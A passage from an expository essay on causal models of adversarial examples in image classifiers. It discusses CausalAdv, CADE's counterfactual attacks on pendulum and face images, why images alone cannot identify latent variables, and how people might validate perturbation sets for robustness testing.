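Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, include the perturbation in their causal graph. They divide the causes of a natural image X into content, which also causes the label, and style, which doesn't. The perturbation E is a separate variable caused by the image, its label and the parameters of the network under attack. Adding E to X gives the altered image. They drew this graph from general knowledge because learning one from image data is very difficult.

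The graph has no arrow from E to the label, so E can't change the label. This is an assumption, and the graph is not evidence for it. The paper's justification is that adversarial changes are usually imperceptible and make no difference to human decisions, which is truth proximity in its usual form.

The paper traces adversarial examples to a correlation between style and label that appears once the image is given. Suppose a scan contains a faint vertical line, which could be a carelessly written 1 or a ruled line on the page. Whether the page is ruled has nothing to do with which digit the writer chose, but once we see the line, learning that the page is ruled makes a 1 less likely. A network can learn many such associations, and an attacker can exploit them. They aren't necessarily mistakes, since someone who knows the page is ruled should be less confident that the line is a 1.

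The defence adds a term to *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from altered images that keep their original labels. The new term also trains the network to predict the label from a representation of style, for original and altered images. The table shows the accuracy of one type of network, at its best point in training, on unaltered images and under an attack that takes 20 small steps to increase the error. No pixel may change by more than 8/255.

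| Data and training method | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% |
| CIFAR-10, with the causal term | 80.42% | 54.44% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 55.98% | 25.15% |
| CIFAR-100, with the causal term | 54.07% | 27.62% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the causal term raises accuracy under attack by about 2.5 percentage points and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 3 points. A second version, built on a different form of adversarial training, gained about 1 point on CIFAR-10. With a larger network and a stronger combination of attacks, the two versions gained 2.0 and 1.6 points.

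These gains are real but don't show that the network has separated style from content. In *CausalAdv*, "style" is the part of the network's internal representation perpendicular to the directions it uses for classification, plus random noise. The training data doesn't mark what counts as style, and the experiments measure accuracy without testing whether this part corresponds to anything like lighting or texture. The extra term might help for some other reason. The method also uses labels both to create the altered images and to learn from them.

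### Starting from a known change

If finding the description of an image is the hard part, we could start from the description instead. A *renderer* is a program that turns a description of a scene into an image. It can draw a pendulum at 20 degrees with the light on the left, and then the same pendulum with the light on the right. We know the angle is the same in both images because we set it, so we don't have to compute τ.

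For a model that reads pendulum angles, however, this also means that we know the correct label of each image, so the renderer removes the circularity in a case where no label was missing. A renderer helps more when the label isn't one of its settings. For example, a renderer for road scenes doesn't contain the answer to "should the driver brake?", but a tester may still be sure that the answer doesn't depend on the colour of a parked car. Even then, the results apply only to rendered scenes until someone shows that the model behaves similarly on photographs.

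A program that starts from a photograph has to recover the description before it can change anything. A *deep structural causal model* tries to do this with neural networks in place of hand-written equations. The steps are the same as in the calculation of the loan applicant's counterfactual savings. The networks estimate the high-level variables and the background terms from the image, someone sets one variable to a new value, and the networks recompute everything that depends on it, including the pixels. The first step is τ again, but it must now keep enough detail to rebuild the image.

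*Where and How to Attack?* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses this procedure to generate what it calls counterfactual adversarial examples. Its method, CADE, comes closer than the other two to applying Freiesleben's roadmap to images. CADE holds the label and its causes fixed and changes only other variables, such as the label's effects. When it changes a variable, it also updates the variables that depend on it, as savings changed with income in the loan example.

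A simplified version of their linear example shows why the consequences matter. Suppose that the length of a shadow equals the angle of a pendulum plus the angle of the light plus some noise, and that the pendulum's angle equals the strength of a push plus some noise. All the noise terms have the same variance. The best linear prediction of the pendulum's angle is

0.5 × push + 0.5 × shadow − 0.5 × light

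If an attacker lengthens only the shadow by 1, the prediction rises by 0.5 although the pendulum hasn't moved. If the attacker changes the light by 1, the shadow also lengthens by 1 and the two effects on the prediction cancel out, so the model uses the light correctly as long as shadows behave as usual. But if the attacker could somehow change the light without changing the shadow, the prediction would fall by 0.5.

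Cai and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The networks classified the pendulum's angle into one of 50 intervals. CADE changed the light (and, as a result, the shadow), the shadow's length, its position, or all three. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. PGD is a standard attack that alters individual pixels.

| What the attack changes | On the network used to design it | On a different network | Chosen at random, no network used |
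|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (PGD) | 100% | 0.8% | – |
| The light | 75.3% | 76.8% | 57.7% |
| The length of the shadow | 98.6% | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| The position of the shadow | 95.0% | 94.7% | 72.2% |
| All three | 99.4% | 98.9% | 87.6% |

The first and third columns are for the network Res-50, and the second is for VGG-16. An attack on pixels exploits the peculiarities of one network, whereas an impossible shadow causes both to misclassify. The attacks worked almost as well on networks that had been adversarially trained to resist pixel changes.

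The second row matters most for a label-free definition. According to the theory, changing the light should do no harm, because it changes no mechanism that the network has learned. Yet about three-quarters of these attacks succeeded, and so did more than half of those with a random change. Cai and colleagues explain that the classifiers had been trained on perfect pictures, while a generative network had drawn the altered ones imperfectly. If this is right, the classifiers were often reacting to flaws in the drawing rather than to the light, and some of the successes in the other rows may have the same cause. The angle stayed the same in the description, but the imperfect picture may no longer show it.

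Cai and colleagues also tested CADE on face photographs from CelebA, which the networks had to classify as young or not. CADE succeeded in 75.8% of attacks on the network used to design them, compared with 100% for several pixel attacks. On a hardened version of the same network, it succeeded in 47.0%, compared with 21.7% for the best of the other attacks. Cai and colleagues say that the lower figure for the original network may be due to an incomplete causal graph. One altered face looked more feminine but was still balding, a combination that they think the networks couldn't handle. It isn't clear that the correct label for such a face stays the same. The graph implies that it does, but a network that redraws a whole face could easily make the person look a few years older or younger.

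The three approaches rely on different graphs, and each uses labels somewhere.

| | Graph | What changes in an attack | Use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | label, fixed causes and manipulations all cause the image | position, rotation and similar manipulations | in training; test images used for adjustment need none |
| *CausalAdv* | content and style cause the image; content causes the label | a small perturbation of the pixels | in training and in designing the attack |
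| Cai and colleagues | a supplied graph of named variables, including the label, behind the image | effects of the label, or other variables that don't cause it | in attacks guided by a network, and in judging success |

CADE can make random changes without labels, and a tester could count prediction changes instead of errors. But someone has to supply the causal graph, and Cai and colleagues say that obtaining the process behind the data remains an open challenge.

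### Why images alone do not fix the variables

Without further assumptions, a network cannot discover the variables behind a collection of images by itself, even with unlimited data.

Suppose two independent variables determine each image of a digit, its thickness z₁ and its slant z₂, and both follow the standard bell curve. Define two new variables:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables w₁ and w₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Since we can recover z₁ and z₂ from them, a network can generate exactly the same images from w₁ and w₂, with the same probabilities, so no collection of images can be evidence for one description over the other. But the two descriptions imply different effects of interventions. Raising z₁ by 1 makes the digit thicker without changing its slant, while raising w₁ by 1 and holding w₂ fixed increases both thickness and slant by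 about 0.71.

Mixing thickness with slant is harmless for a digit classifier. But if the supposed "slant" variable also included something that distinguishes a 4 from a 9, a tester who changed it would turn some 4s into 9s and count the classifier's correct answers as errors.

Information from outside the images can remove the ambiguity. People might label the thickness of some digits or supply pairs of images taken before and after a known change. Zhang and colleagues tell their network which training images are clean and which are manipulated, which helps it separate manipulations from writing style. Cai and colleagues use a generative model that its designers describe as weakly supervised, meaning that it gets some guidance about the variables. Such information may take less work to collect than labels for every altered image.

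We can detect some faults in a learned model without any labels. If we set a digit's thickness to the value it already has, the model should return the same image. It should also return the original if we make the digit thicker and then thinner by the same amount. However, a network that always returned its input unchanged would pass both tests. We therefore also have to check that the digit did get thicker, which a simple program can measure, and that it is still the same digit, which takes a person or a classifier.

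More realistic pictures don't remove this problem. An image generator might produce a flawless photograph of the same dog in different light but also change the dog's ears slightly, much as GPT-4o corrected typing errors in the reviews it rewrote for Reber and colleagues.

### Checking a whole family of changes

People could instead check a type of change once. They might look at a few hundred digits before and after shifts of up to three pixels, agree that the digit always stays the same, and let a program apply such shifts to millions of unlabelled images. This answers the circularity objection fairly well. People still make the judgement that τ was supposed to provide, but only for a sample of the images.

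They have validated a perturbation set, much like the rotations and paraphrases in metamorphic testing. A causal graph could reduce the checking. Five variables, such as position, size, slant, thickness and brightness, with ten settings each, give 50 settings to check one at a time but 100,000 combinations. If the graph correctly shows that none of the five affects the label, nobody has to check the combinations.

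The graph could easily be wrong about this. A digit may be readable when it is very thin or very faint, but not when it is both. If the label is what people read, thickness and brightness each affect the label under some conditions, and testing each one separately would miss this. Testers would have to check combinations too, starting with the most extreme ones.

Invisible noise is harder to validate in this way because each of the 784 pixel values can go up or down separately, unlike a single variable with ten settings. As with relabelling, a random sample isn't enough, and people have to look at noise that attackers have chosen.

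### Comparing a map with people

Whether a higher-level description can replace labels is partly an empirical question. Researchers could build a τ without using the model under test, then compare how it and people with plenty of time classify pairs of images as the same or different. The pairs should include photographs with and without invisible noise, which τ should classify as the same, and digits before and after being redrawn as other digits, which it should classify as different. They should also include pairs that an attacker has designed to fool τ, since a τ that works only on untampered images is no use for judging adversarial examples.

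The researchers would also have to count the labels and other human judgements used to build τ, and train an ordinary robust classifier with the same number. If τ matched people's judgements of the attacker's pairs much more often than the classifier did, the causal description would be adding something that labels alone could not. If the two did about equally well, an evaluator could just use the classifier. If both failed, showing the pairs to people directly would be better.

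Lung scans would be a more interesting test than digits. Technicians can judge whether two scans show the same structures but can't supply the diagnosis, so a τ learned from their judgements would contain no diagnostic labels. Radiologists could then diagnose a sample of the pairs that τ classed as the same, without knowing which scans were paired. If they often gave the two scans in a pair different diagnoses, even after accounting for how often they disagree about a single scan, the description would omit something that matters for the diagnosis.
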